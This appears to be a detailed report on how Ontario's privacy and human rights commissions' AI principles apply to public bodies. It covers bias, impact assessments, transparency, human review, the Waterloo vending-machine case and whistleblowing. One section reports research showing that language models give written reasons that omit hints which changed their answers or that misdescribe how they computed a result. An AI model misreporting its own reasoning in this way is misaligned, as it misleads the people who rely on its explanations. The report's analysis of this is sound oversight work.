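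Comparable figures on disability are scarce, partly because the groups are small. As with the AI scribes, a small test that finds no errors proves little. A tool that wrongly flags 6% of honest students with a certain disability would have about a 16% chance of flagging none in a group of 30 such students.

In *Fraser*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that statistics are not always required, and that evidence about a group's circumstances can be enough if the effect is obvious. Software that treats looking away from the screen as suspicious will plainly cause trouble for a blind student who uses a screen reader, and a university can foresee this before the first exam.

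### Looking for bias without collecting too much

To detect less obvious effects, an institution has to know who belongs to which group. It then faces the same conflict as the snow-clearing town, between checking for bias and collecting little personal information. The privacy principle requires institutions to correct bias in training data, which they can hardly do without information about groups. The two bodies must therefore regard checking for bias as a legitimate purpose.

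The OHRC went further in health care in April 2025, when it endorsed a statement that calls on the health system to improve how it collects and uses data on race (Khan, 2025, *OHRC endorses statement on race-based health data*). The assessment tool it wrote with the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, also warns that an organization can't defend its failure to notice discrimination by blaming privacy law.

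An institution can still limit what it collects:

- **Test on volunteers.** The university could pay people to sit mock exams and state their race or disability. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 6%, it would need about 370 honest volunteers in each group. It would not have to ask its other students anything.
- **Keep the data separate.** If it needs results from real exams, it could run a voluntary survey and have an office that plays no part in misconduct cases match the answers to the flags. Professors would see only the totals, and the office would delete the matched records afterwards. Students who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, which could distort the result.
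- **Estimate group membership.** Software can guess ethnic origin from names or postal codes. This avoids asking people but gets many of them wrong, and some would find a secret guess about their race more offensive than a question.

Testing on volunteers is the best place to start because it can reveal a fault before the software affects anyone's grades. It is less effective at finding errors that depend on people's everyday circumstances. For example, testing paid volunteers in a quiet room will not reveal that the software flags parents whose children walk in.

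### The human rights impact assessment

The IPC and OHRC want institutions to assess a system's effect on human rights before using it. They recommend doing so with the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024), by the Law Commission of Ontario and the OHRC. The Law Commission of Ontario (2025) traces the assessment to its 2022 report, which called for a tool made in Ontario, and says the Canadian Human Rights Commission collaborated closely on the assessment.

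An organization should complete the assessment when it first develops the idea, again before release, within 90 days of any material change, and every year. Completing it does not protect anyone from liability. Part A has 26 questions. The university in the first invented example might answer them like this:

| Questions | Subject | The university's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Function, purpose, who could benefit or suffer, and the alternatives | Finds possible cheating; could supervise exams in a hall instead |
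| 5–9 | Influence on decisions, areas covered by human rights law, biometrics, tracking of behaviour, and influence on a large scale | Yes to 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the system is high-risk |
| 10–13 | Past bias in the area, who is affected, and historically disadvantaged groups | Yes to 10 and 13 |
| 14–17 | Differences in results, and factors that stand in for a protected ground | Wrongly flags group B three times as often |
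| 18–19 | Gaps in the data and whether the organization can fill them | Too few students with disabilities to test |
| 20–22 | Whether the system helps a disadvantaged group, harms people, or has a justification | No, yes and no |
| 23–26 | Accessibility, accommodation and the interests of children | Offers exams in person; some students are 17 |

The answers place a system in one of six categories, from "not high risk" to high risk with unjustified differential treatment. If a system falls in the last category, the organization should consider limiting or abandoning it. Part B has 33 questions about reducing the risk, covering internal procedures, disclosure, data quality, consultation with the people affected, and testing. One question is which measure of fairness the organization chose and why, though the tool doesn't recommend a particular measure.

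The threshold for high risk is low. A system meets it if it influences a decision and operates in an area such as health care, education or government services, and these areas cover much of what public bodies do. The town's snow-clearing ranking would qualify. The definition is therefore a poor guide to when people should have the right to opt out of high-risk automated decisions, because institutions would have to offer a human alternative for nearly everything.

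The scoring also contains a serious error. Question 21 asks whether the system harms people, and question 22 asks whether there is a justification. Under the tool's rules, a "yes" to any of questions 20 to 22 puts a discriminatory system in the category for permitted exceptions. The university answered "yes" only to question 21, so its software would count as an exception because it harms students. The note under question 22 is also backwards: it says that a system without a justification probably does not discriminate. Until the two commissions correct this, an institution should treat only a "yes" to question 20 or 22 as a sign of a possible exception, and get legal advice before relying on it.

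The questions are still useful, particularly those about alternatives and missing data, which match what the court expected of the school district in *Moore*. The University of Waterloo's *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators* (2025) adapts the tool for teaching.

### Hiring and personalized prices

Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job postings whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The duty concerns how employers choose people, although DLA Piper (2025) describes it as covering AI that helps draft the posting. The regulation defines AI in the same broad terms as the Principles, so even fairly simple ranking software probably counts as AI.

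The notice in the job posting tells applicants that software may assess them but not what it looks for. The impact assessment gives the example of software that learns from the résumés of a mostly white and male workforce, which will look for similar people. It may mark down gaps in employment, which are more common among women because they take more time off to care for children, or reward competitive sports, which more men have played. To follow the human rights principle, a hospital would have to test its hiring software for such patterns as well as disclose its use.

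The OHRC has warned about surveillance pricing, in which a business uses AI and personal data to set a different price for each customer. *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code* (Dino, 2026) reported the warning on 2 November 2026. The OHRC gave hypothetical examples, such as a woman who pays more than a man for a ride late at night and a person with a mobility disability who pays more for food delivery.

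The delivery company could charge this customer more without knowing about her disability. Its software might predict that she will pay more just because she orders in every kind of weather and never picks up her own food. Her disability would still be a factor in the price, and the company's intentions would not matter. Similarly, an expert told members of Parliament that people with religious or health-based diets could pay more for groceries, according to The Canadian Press' *Surveillance pricing could lead to more expensive groceries for some, MPs hear* (2026).

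Customers have trouble proving any of this because they can't see what others pay. New York has required businesses to disclose personalized pricing since November 2025, and Manitoba's government has proposed a ban. According to Retail Insider's *Surveillance Pricing in Canada Raises Consumer Transparency Concerns*, Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, said he would not follow Manitoba. The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told a parliamentary committee on 23 November that he would write guidance on how current privacy law applies (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner calls for transparency on surveillance pricing*).

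For now, the OHRC is pointing Ontario businesses to the impact assessment and the Principles, although it wrote the Principles for public bodies. The assessment suits businesses well because it includes questions specifically about purchasing habits and the cost of services.

### Protest and surveillance

The principle's last paragraph, on the Charter, requires government bodies to ensure that AI does not "unduly target participants in public or social movements" or surveil marginalized communities so heavily that it impedes their freedom to associate. The Charter applies only to government action, so this requirement covers police forces and cities but not private companies. Courts have often, but not always, treated universities as outside the Charter.

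The word "unduly" leaves room for legitimate police work, and the Charter allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them. Suppose someone throws a bottle during a march and injures a bystander. Police have a specific reason to use face recognition to identify the thrower from a video. If they run the same software on everyone in the video and keep a list of names, they record hundreds of people for exercising a constitutional right. Some of those people may stay home from the next march, even if the police never use the list.

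Surveillance of a community can also grow without anyone intending it. A police force might send more patrols to one neighbourhood because software predicts more crime there, based on past arrests. The extra patrols make more arrests, even if crime is no higher there than elsewhere, and the software treats those arrests as evidence that its prediction was right.

If police use software that directs patrols using only the number of arrests on each street, privacy law may not help the residents, because such totals usually identify nobody. The IPC and OHRC therefore extend the duty not to reinforce discrimination to "pseudonymous or anonymous data". The IPC probably could not order the police to stop using the totals, but the OHRC could open an inquiry or bring a case under the Human Rights Code if the patrols mainly affected a racialized community.

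## What institutions must disclose and explain

Residents cannot object to software that directs police patrols if they don't know it exists. The transparency principle addresses this by requiring AI systems to be visible, understandable, explainable and traceable. Institutions must meet each of these four requirements separately, although the terms overlap in meaning.

### The four parts of transparency

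Suppose a city uses software to rank applications for subsidized housing. A household gets two points for each month it has waited (up to 40 points), 30 points if it is homeless, and ten points for each child (up to 30 points). Amira has waited 14 months and has one child. She sleeps on a friend's sofa, which a clerk entered as "housed", so she has 28 + 10 = 38 points. Recent tenants needed about 55.

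- **Visible** means that the public knows about the system. The IPC and OHRC want a public account of it in plain language, from design to retirement. The account should cover the system's purpose, the sources of any personal data behind it, and how its outputs may affect people.
- **Understandable** means that the city itself knows how the software works and why it makes mistakes, such as missing people who sleep on sofas. The city has to keep enough technical information to account for its decisions, and the vendor should make the system clear enough for the city to do so.
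- **Explainable** means that the city can give both the how and the why of an output. It can show Amira the formula and tell her that she got no points for homelessness.
- **Traceable** means that the city can put together a thorough account of the model, its data and its monitoring. If Amira complains two years later, the city can check which version of the formula ranked her.

The explanation shows Amira that the city has wrongly recorded her as having a home. She can then correct the record, which raises her score by 30 points, to 68.

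A city can easily meet one part and fail another, for example by announcing the software on its website without knowing how it works because the vendor keeps the formula secret. The difference between "understandable" and "explainable" is less clear, since both involve knowing how a system operates. The most sensible reading is that "understandable" applies to the system in general and "explainable" to particular outputs. The level of detail can vary with the audience. Amira needs a paragraph, while an IPC investigator might need the formula and the test results.

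### Telling people when they are dealing with AI

As part of visibility, the IPC and OHRC want institutions to tell people when they are dealing with AI, such as a chatbot, and when AI has generated something they are given to read. The second duty goes beyond the Directive, which requires disclosure only for direct contact with AI and for decisions about people.

In December 2025, the Government of Ontario launched a chatbot to answer policy questions from more than 10,000 social assistance workers. If a worker pastes its answer into an email to a client, the client is reading AI-generated information, so the Principles call for notice. If the worker uses the chatbot to find the right rule, reads the rule and replies in her own words, notice seems unnecessary. The IPC and OHRC do not make this distinction, and without it an institution might have to label almost everything its staff write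 with the AI in their office software.

Under its *AI disclosure statement*, Destination Ontario, the provincial tourism agency, labels published content only if AI has materially influenced it, so a spelling correction needs no label. But the standard label is vague because it uses the same wording for an article that AI wrote and a photograph that AI retouched. The placement of a notice also matters. Kosseim criticized McMaster for scattering its notice about exam software.

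### What a buyer can know about a language model

Now suppose the city replaces its formula with a large language model from a vendor. The model reads each applicant's file and produces a priority score from 0 to 100, with a paragraph of reasons. It generates both by predicting one piece of text after another, using billions of numbers adjusted during training instead of a table of points that someone could look up.

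The IPC and OHRC list the records that could make a system traceable, citing a European Parliament research paper on AI in health care. The list suits a hospital that trains its own model on scans. It includes hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer chooses for a model and its training, such as the number of layers. The city would have much less to show for the language model than for its old formula:

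| Record | Points formula | Language model from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Known | Known |
| Type of algorithm | Addition | Known in outline |
| Hyperparameters | None | Rarely available |
| Steps before and after the model runs | Known | The city knows its own steps but not the vendor's |
| Training data | None | Usually a general description at most |
| Performance, failures and evaluations | The city can measure them | The city can measure them |

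Ontario's government has already had this problem with a different kind of AI. Its Document Verification Service, from the payments company Interac, uses face recognition to let people prove their identity online. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had bought a proprietary product that "lacked transparency" about how it makes decisions, although ministries are supposed to choose products that can provide an explanation of their decisions.

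If the service rejected Amira, the ministry could tell her that the software had compared her face with a photo and found no match. It might not be able to tell her whether the cause was bad lighting, an old photo or software that is less accurate on faces like hers. The ministry has since said that it is formalizing what it expects from vendors on transparency and documentation. It also lets people use other channels, such as going in person, which would help Amira get the service but wouldn't explain the rejection.

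### Why a model's reasons can mislead

The reasons a language model generates for a score may not describe what produced the score. The model generates these reasons on request, in the same way it generates the score.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

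In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

Results depend heavily on the test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found such unfaithful reasoning in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that left out most of the hints in the first experiment. Vendors have since replaced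 these models, so the percentages do not apply to products on sale today. The results still show that a city should not assume a model's reasons are accurate, even if the model did well on one test.

Another applicant's file might contain a note that a city councillor phoned about it. The model gives that family 80 points, and its output lists the family's three children as the reason. If the note raised the score, the city would be giving a false explanation in good faith, and an applicant who appealed would argue about the wrong factor.

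The city can test for this without knowing the vendor's secrets by running the file 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the average falls from 80 to 60, the note mattered, regardless of the model's stated reasons. The test finds only the influences that someone thinks to check, and the city would have to repeat it after each update to the model.

### Does the principle rule out commercial language models?

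Institutions "must be able to describe" the rationale behind outputs. Read literally, this requirement rules out most large models, because even vendors can trace only parts of how one reaches an answer. The letter to the head of the public service supports this reading. In it, the IPC and OHRC say they expect institutions to understand and publicly disclose how their systems operate, and that the documentation should account for the models and the training data.

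The more lenient reading is that an institution can explain the decision process around the model: which documents the model processed, what instructions it was given, who checked the result and what that person relied on. This reading also has good support in the Principles, which expressly cover large language models. Their duty to label AI-generated information would be pointless if no institution could use a system that generates it. The traceability list gives records that an account "can include", so an account that omits a hyperparameter does not automatically fail.

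The lenient reading is right about records, but it goes too far on explanations. The IPC and OHRC ask institutions to explain how and why an AI system produced its outputs. An institution may adjust the level of detail for its audience, but this hardly allows it to leave out the reasons. If the model's score determines Amira's place in the queue, describing the committee that received the score does not explain why she has that place.

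The text therefore supports the strict reading where an AI output largely determines what happens to a person. An official who uses a model only to search or draft, and then decides for her own reasons, can explain the decision by giving those reasons. The IPC and OHRC do not make this distinction, but without it the principle would either forbid the government's own chatbots or require an explanation that nobody has.

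The city could still use a language model to extract facts from each housing application, such as the number of children and where the family sleeps. A clerk could check those facts against the file before the old formula ranked the applicants. The model might have extracted the detail about the sofa. The formula would calculate Amira's rank by addition, and anyone could check the facts used.

### The government's AI inventory

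The first priority of the Government of Ontario's *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* is "No AI in secret". The list of AI uses that the Directive requires, the Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS* (OPS stands for Ontario Public Service), first appeared on 1 December 2025, a year after the Directive took effect. In August 2026 it had three entries:

- a generative AI assistant for civil servants, launched in May 2024
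- REGi, which finds and counts requirements in Ontario's nearly 3,500 statutes and regulations, launched in June 2025
- the chatbot for social assistance staff

Each entry has nine fields: name, ministry, description, launch date, AI capabilities, whether the system is autonomous, human involvement, users and data. All three tools are internal. The human involvement field has the same sentence in all three entries: a person types a prompt and interprets the output. That sentence doesn't cover what a social assistance worker should do if the chatbot seems wrong.

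There are no fields for the vendor, the level of risk, test results or impact assessments. The government also asks ministries to choose system names that do not reveal the vendor. However, a table in the Auditor General's report lists the companies involved in six key systems as of September 2025, including Google, whose Gemini model powers REGi.

Only two of those six systems clearly appear in the inventory, assuming that the generative AI assistant is Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which launched in the same month. Two others were due by December 2025: a wide release of Copilot for Microsoft 365, and a chatbot that answers staff questions about driver and vehicle transactions. Neither had its own entry in August 2026. The public cannot tell whether they were late, whether the government left them out on purpose, or whether it counted Copilot for Microsoft 365 as part of the assistant.

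The Government of Ontario publishes its grounds for leaving systems out of its AI inventory on the page that introduces it, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*. The inventory excludes provincial agencies, the broader public sector, emergency uses, systems still in planning, and uses that experts consider too sensitive for reasons such as law enforcement or commercial confidentiality.

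Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of fraud detection methods would help fraudsters. But the government could publish the number of systems it withholds without revealing much. The inventory also leaves out planned systems, listing them only once they are in use. This is harder to reconcile with the Principles, which call for a public account that begins with design.

The Directive requires provincial agencies to publish their own lists. No equivalent rule applies to hospitals, universities or cities, so Amira's city could keep its ranking software off any public list.

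### Freedom-of-information requests for AI records

People can request information that an institution does not publish. The inventory has no usage figures, for example, but Global News obtained government presentations through a request and learned that more than 15,000 civil servants used Copilot every week.

The Government of Ontario's *Plan to Protect Ontario Act (Budget Measures), 2026* (2026) made ministers' office records unavailable through access requests and changed the access rules for other public bodies. Most of the access changes took effect on 1 July 2026 and apply to both provincial and municipal bodies, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained* (2026).

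The definition of a "record" now expressly includes data in any form, which helps people who want AI records. A city would struggle to argue that Amira's score is not a record just because it exists only in a database. The law already covered much digital information, so the change is more a clarification than a new right.

Most of the other changes make requests slower. Institutions used to have 30 calendar days to respond and now have 45 business days, which is at least nine weeks. They can extend the deadline a second time in some circumstances, and release records for large requests in stages. For provincial bodies, the response period now starts only when a request describes the records clearly enough, although the institution has to help with the wording. This requirement is particularly hard to meet for AI, because people can't easily describe the records of a system that nobody has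 disclosed. Separately, Global News' *Inside the Ford government’s pause on all freedom of information requests* reported that the government paused all requests for more than a week in 2026.

The act also removes some records from the system entirely, including cyber security assessments and records naming the outside software that school boards allow to access pupils' personal information, when institutions prepare or collect them under EDSTA. Parents should still receive the notices that boards have had to give them since July. But a journalist comparing the AI tutors used across Ontario could not get those records, and would have to look for contracts or other records outside the exclusion. The province also no longer has to publish its index of personal information banks, which described the personal data it held and how it used that data.

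Older limits on access to records matter at least as much for language models. A request covers only records that an institution holds or controls, and the institution can withhold trade secrets that a vendor supplied in confidence if disclosure would harm the vendor. Requesters will therefore usually be unable to get a vendor's training data. The city's own instructions to the model, its test results and its logs of past scores are easier to get, if the city kept them and its contract gives it control of any logs on the vendor's servers.

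From 1 January 2027, municipal bodies will also have to write a privacy impact assessment before they collect personal information, as provincial institutions already do. Amira could then request her city's assessment of the housing software, even if the city had never published it.

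## Who answers for an AI system

Even with the assessment, Amira has to find someone at the city who can correct her ranking. The clerk may blame the software, the IT department may say it only installed the software, and the vendor has no contract with her. Under the accountability principle, the city should have decided who is responsible before it ranked anyone.

### A named person in charge

The IPC and OHRC want institutions to define roles and oversight procedures that cover a system's whole life. They also want each institution to name one or more people who oversee the system and can pause or retire it if its outputs become unsafe, invalid or unreliable.

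The city could put its director of housing in charge, because she already runs the waiting list. An analyst would test the rankings every three months, and clerks would check the facts in each file. The head of IT would be a poor choice, since he would notice if the software crashed but not if it put families in the wrong order. The director also needs the power to suspend the ranking without a council vote. Otherwise, the city will keep allocating homes by a formula she knows is wrong until the council votes.

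The Government of Ontario's Directive gives this kind of power to one official, the chief information security officer, who must stop any activity that poses an imminent and serious security risk. It gives nobody an explicit duty to stop a system that is secure but unreliable.

### Do human reviewers catch errors?

The accountability principle also calls for a human in the loop who can intervene in real time. The two bodies do not specify whether that person must approve every output, as a caseworker does when signing each refusal of rent assistance, or only be able to step in, like a nurse who can override triage software.

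Both arrangements depend on the person noticing the mistake. The Directive warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated result even when other information contradicts it. Experts are prone to it too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

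| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training people about AI does not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the planted errors did not lower scores in the three sound cases, they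 lowered them by about 28 points in the three flawed ones.

Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In the 2025 study *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. A hospital therefore can't dismiss concerns about biased hiring software by saying that a manager makes the final decision.

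The evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each child. A technical fault once caused the software to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Two years later, Cheng and colleagues reported that the staff's own decisions had reduced the difference between Black and white children in the rate of referral for investigation to 9%, from the 20% that would have resulted if they had simply followed the software.

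The call screeners had an advantage over the radiologists because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history. The radiologists and the software had only the same image. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a related pattern in 2024 when they pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

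Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer has information the software lacks. For rent assistance, the caseworker could phone the applicant and write down her own view before she sees the software's output. She also needs enough time. A caseworker with 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, and if she misses an error at that speed, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the workload.

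The city can measure whether review works. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants. If caseworkers catch 20% of these errors, 40 families still lose their assistance, compared with ten if they catch 80%. To estimate the actual rate, the city could add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch.

Besides catching errors, a person can consider facts that the form has no field for. For example, an applicant can tell a caseworker that her landlord has just died and the estate wants her out. This works only if the caseworker talks to her and has the authority to change the result.

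### What the two assessments ask

The IPC and OHRC also want institutions to assess risks before they start. Besides the human rights assessment, they name a privacy impact assessment, which examines how an institution handles personal information, and an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines how an automated system affects people.

Ontario law requires only the first. Since July 2025 the duty has covered provincial institutions, such as ministries, colleges, universities and hospitals, unless a regulation exempts them. In January 2027 it extends to municipal institutions, including school boards, police boards and libraries, as Open Council's *Privacy Impact Assessments (PIA) required for provincial institutions* (2026) explains.

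For the second, institutions can use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which is free to reuse. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete the assessment and publish the results before they put an automated decision system into production.

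Suppose a university wants software to rank applications for emergency bursaries, using students' stated income and their purchases with a campus card. The two assessments would cover different ground:

| | Privacy impact assessment under FIPPA | Federal algorithmic impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why does the university need the card purchases? | Why automate the ranking at all? |
| Authority | What law allows it to use them? | Who is responsible for the project? |
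| Data | What types, from what sources, and for how long? | Is the data good enough for this decision? |
| People | Which staff positions have access? | Whom does the ranking affect, and how badly? |
| Safeguards | How will it prevent theft, loss or misuse, and limit the harm? | How will it ensure data quality, fair procedure and privacy? |
| Result | A written assessment, which the IPC can demand to see | A published impact level from I to IV |

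The subjects in the right-hand column come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). At levels III and IV, a human has to make the final decision. A system with more than half of the possible risk points is at level III or above, but the tool takes 15% off the score if the institution earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, such as consulting widely and documenting its data well. If the university's bursary software scored 58%, this reduction would move it from level III to level II, where it may decide without a human reviewer.

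The privacy assessment has gaps too. The statute doesn't require an institution to check whether the software works, so a lawful use of personal information can still produce useless rankings. The duty to assess also begins with a new collection of information. An institution must update its assessment before it significantly changes the purpose of using the information, but it may have no assessment to update for records it collected before July 2025. A university that trains a model on student records from 2019 could argue that the duty doesn't apply, although FIPPA's limits on reusing the records still would. The IPC and OHRC's request for an assessment isn't limited to new collections of information.

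In August 2026, the IPC updated its guide to these assessments for municipal institutions. Di Felice (2026) notes that the guide's general advice hardly changed, so a city that followed the earlier version should have little to redo.

### The vending machines at Waterloo

The University of Waterloo skipped this step. In October 2023, it hired Adaria Vending Services to run 29 snack machines on its main campus, and Adaria installed them in December. Two months later, one of the machines malfunctioned and displayed the message "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe – Application Error". Students complained to the IPC that the machines had captured their faces without their knowledge.

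Despite the file's name, the software detected faces but did not recognize anyone. According to the report by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, a camera filmed continuously. When the software found a face, it compared the features with a library of hundreds of thousands of faces to estimate the person's age and gender. It also counted people who walked past, so the camera could film people who bought nothing. The images stayed in memory for milliseconds. After each sale, the machine uploaded the time, the estimates and the number of people to the manufacturer's servers.

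The university said it had known nothing about this, and Adaria apparently hadn't either. Adaria had bought or leased the machines from the food company Mars. Mars had contracted with a software company, Invenda, to manufacture them, and Invenda had installed face detection software from another company. The university had no contract with Mars or Invenda, and during the investigation it named the wrong company as the software's maker. The IPC issued its first report on 11 June 2025, according to Imprint's *Information watchdog addresses UW responsibility in vending machine privacy violations* (2025). It issued a corrected version on 27 August after the wrongly named company pointed out the mistake.

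The university co-operated but argued throughout that the IPC had no jurisdiction, or at least less than it claimed. John Gayle, the IPC's investigator, rejected each argument:

| The university's argument | Gayle's answer |
|---|---|
| Selling snacks is commercial, so federal privacy law applies and FIPPA does not | FIPPA covers a university's commercial activities too, and both laws can apply at once |
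| The machines collected no personal information | They captured identifiable faces, and FIPPA's rules on collection cover information that nobody records |
| It never hired Adaria to detect faces, so the IPC should look only at how it managed vendors | The university is responsible for personal information that vendors collect on its behalf |
| The machines are gone and the data deleted | The IPC still needs assurance of the deletion and that this will not happen again |

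The second argument mattered most, because without personal information there would have been no breach. The university said that the sensor's resolution was too low to identify anyone. But the images were at least 640 pixels wide, and research that Gayle cited suggests that about 20 pixels across a face, or a thirty-second of that width, can be enough to identify a stranger. The software's manual included a sample image of photographic quality.

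Gayle found few faults in the contract. It required Adaria and its subcontractors to follow FIPPA, protect personal information and destroy it at the end, and it let the university send in an auditor. The failure came during procurement. Staff didn't complete the university's own risk questionnaire, which asks about new technology with "surveillance capabilities", because they thought the machines would handle only payment information.

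They had reason to look more closely. In its proposal, Adaria said it was working with Mars to test innovations and would install new "intelligent" machines. According to a brochure, the machines needed places where many people pass or linger. Adaria also promised in the proposal to use no subcontractors, which was hard to reconcile with its reliance on Mars.

Gayle concluded that an assessment would probably have exposed the technology. This is plausible, but only if someone had asked Mars or Invenda what each sensor was for. Staff who believed the machines read only payment cards could have completed the questionnaire on that assumption. FIPPA now requires an assessment, but the assessment covers the information an institution "intends to collect", so staff could still make the same mistake.

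The university accepted Gayle's recommendations to review its privacy policies and investigate technology properly before buying it. Adaria could stock, monitor and repair the machines, but the university remained responsible for what the machines collected. A hospital that buys an AI scribe is in a similar position if the vendor rents its language model from a second company and stores recordings with a third. The hospital's assessment should name all three companies and state what each receives.

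### Recording choices and answering challenges

Waterloo also failed to give the IPC any record of why it had skipped the assessment. The IPC advises institutions to write down their reasons even when they conclude that they don't need an assessment. The Principles extend this advice to every choice about how to design and apply an AI system.

If a choice affects a particular group, the institution should tell the group and let it challenge both the choice and the results. This is broader than an ordinary appeal. For example, if the university decides to give part-time students fewer bursary points, an association of disabled students could object before the software refuses anyone. The university's record should show why it chose that rule and what alternatives it considered.

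Institutions also need a way to receive questions and complaints about how a system reached a decision. The IPC and OHRC do not specify who should decide these complaints. The manager who bought the software has an interest in defending it, so someone else should decide them and have the power to change the result.

### One complaint and four public bodies

Suppose the university's own process fails. Noor takes fewer courses because of a chronic illness, and the software ranks her too low for a bursary. She later learns that it gave part-time students fewer points and used her card purchases without her consent. The university had never tested it or told students about it. Four public bodies could deal with parts of this:

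| Body | What it could look into | The most it could do |
|---|---|---|
| IPC | The reuse of her purchases and any missing privacy assessment | Order the university to stop using the purchases and destroy information it should not have kept |
| Human Rights Tribunal | Whether the lower score for part-time students discriminates against her because of her disability | Award compensation and order the university to change the ranking |
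| OHRC | Whether such software disadvantages disabled students generally | Open an inquiry, bring its own case or join hers |
| Ontario Ombudsman | Whether the university treated her unreasonably, including by relying on untested software | Investigate, publish its findings and recommend a remedy |

Noor would have to divide her complaint. The IPC could stop the university from using her purchases but couldn't give her the bursary. The Ombudsman, who usually expects people to use internal appeals first, could consider almost all of her complaint but couldn't order the university to do anything. She normally has one year to apply to the Tribunal.

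None of the four could simply order the university to test its software or tell students that it uses AI. The IPC might be able to require part of this by enforcing FIPPA's duty to use accurate personal information, and the Tribunal could require testing to remedy discrimination. If the software ranked Noor too low because of a programming error unrelated to her disability, she would depend mostly on the Ombudsman. A court could set aside an unfair decision, but the case might cost more than the bursary is worth.

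The routes also depend on the institution. The Ombudsman does not oversee hospitals. Patients can complain to a separate Patient Ombudsman, who also makes only recommendations. The IPC's powers over cities are weaker until 1 January 2027, when it will be able to review their information practices and make binding orders, as WeirFoulds explains.

### Where whistleblower protection stops

Noor might never learn about the card purchases unless an employee reported them. The Principles call for protecting such an employee from reprisal.

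FIPPA has had a whistleblowing section since 29 January 2025, according to Cardy, but it protects only the whistleblower's identity. Under the Government of Ontario's Bill 194, anyone with reasonable grounds can report a breach of FIPPA to the IPC and ask for confidentiality. If the IPC promises confidentiality, it must keep the person's name secret. The section does not forbid employers from punishing whistleblowers they identify on their own.

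If only three analysts know that the bursary software uses card purchases, the university can easily guess who reported it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario made this point in its *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024), before the bill passed. It asked for a ban on retaliation like the one in PHIPA, which already protects a nurse who reports a breach involving health records. It also wanted protection for people who report breaches of EDSTA, with fines of up to $5,000 for employers who retaliate, but the legislature added neither measure.

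FIPPA's section does not cover an analyst who reports inaccurate bursary rankings that involve no breach of privacy law. The Code protects people from reprisal for refusing to infringe someone's rights under it, which could help an employee who refuses to apply a discriminatory ranking. Ontario's public service law protects staff of ministries and many agencies who report wrongdoing, but not staff of universities, hospitals or cities. Its definition of wrongdoing covers breaches of statutes, grave dangers and gross mismanagement, so a ministry employee who reports a minor breach of the AI Directive might not be protected.

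From 1 January 2027, municipal employees will have a similar right to report confidentially. Until the law forbids retaliation more broadly, an institution can ban it in its employment policies and let staff report concerns to someone outside the team that runs the system.

### The missing enforcement body

The commissions end the principle by calling for an independent body that can enforce all six principles and require corrections. In its 2024 submission, the IPC had made the more limited proposal that EDSTA open with a purpose clause setting out the same six requirements for AI. These included validity and reliability, which the IPC had therefore adopted as a principle months before the government's Directive took effect.

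It also asked for compliance with the act to be reviewed independently of the government. But the clause it drafted about its own role only confirmed its existing powers, so it would probably still have had no authority over AI systems that handle no personal information.

The Law Commission of Ontario (2024) objected that the bill acknowledged privacy but not human rights. After the bill passed, Kosseim said the lack of explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*).

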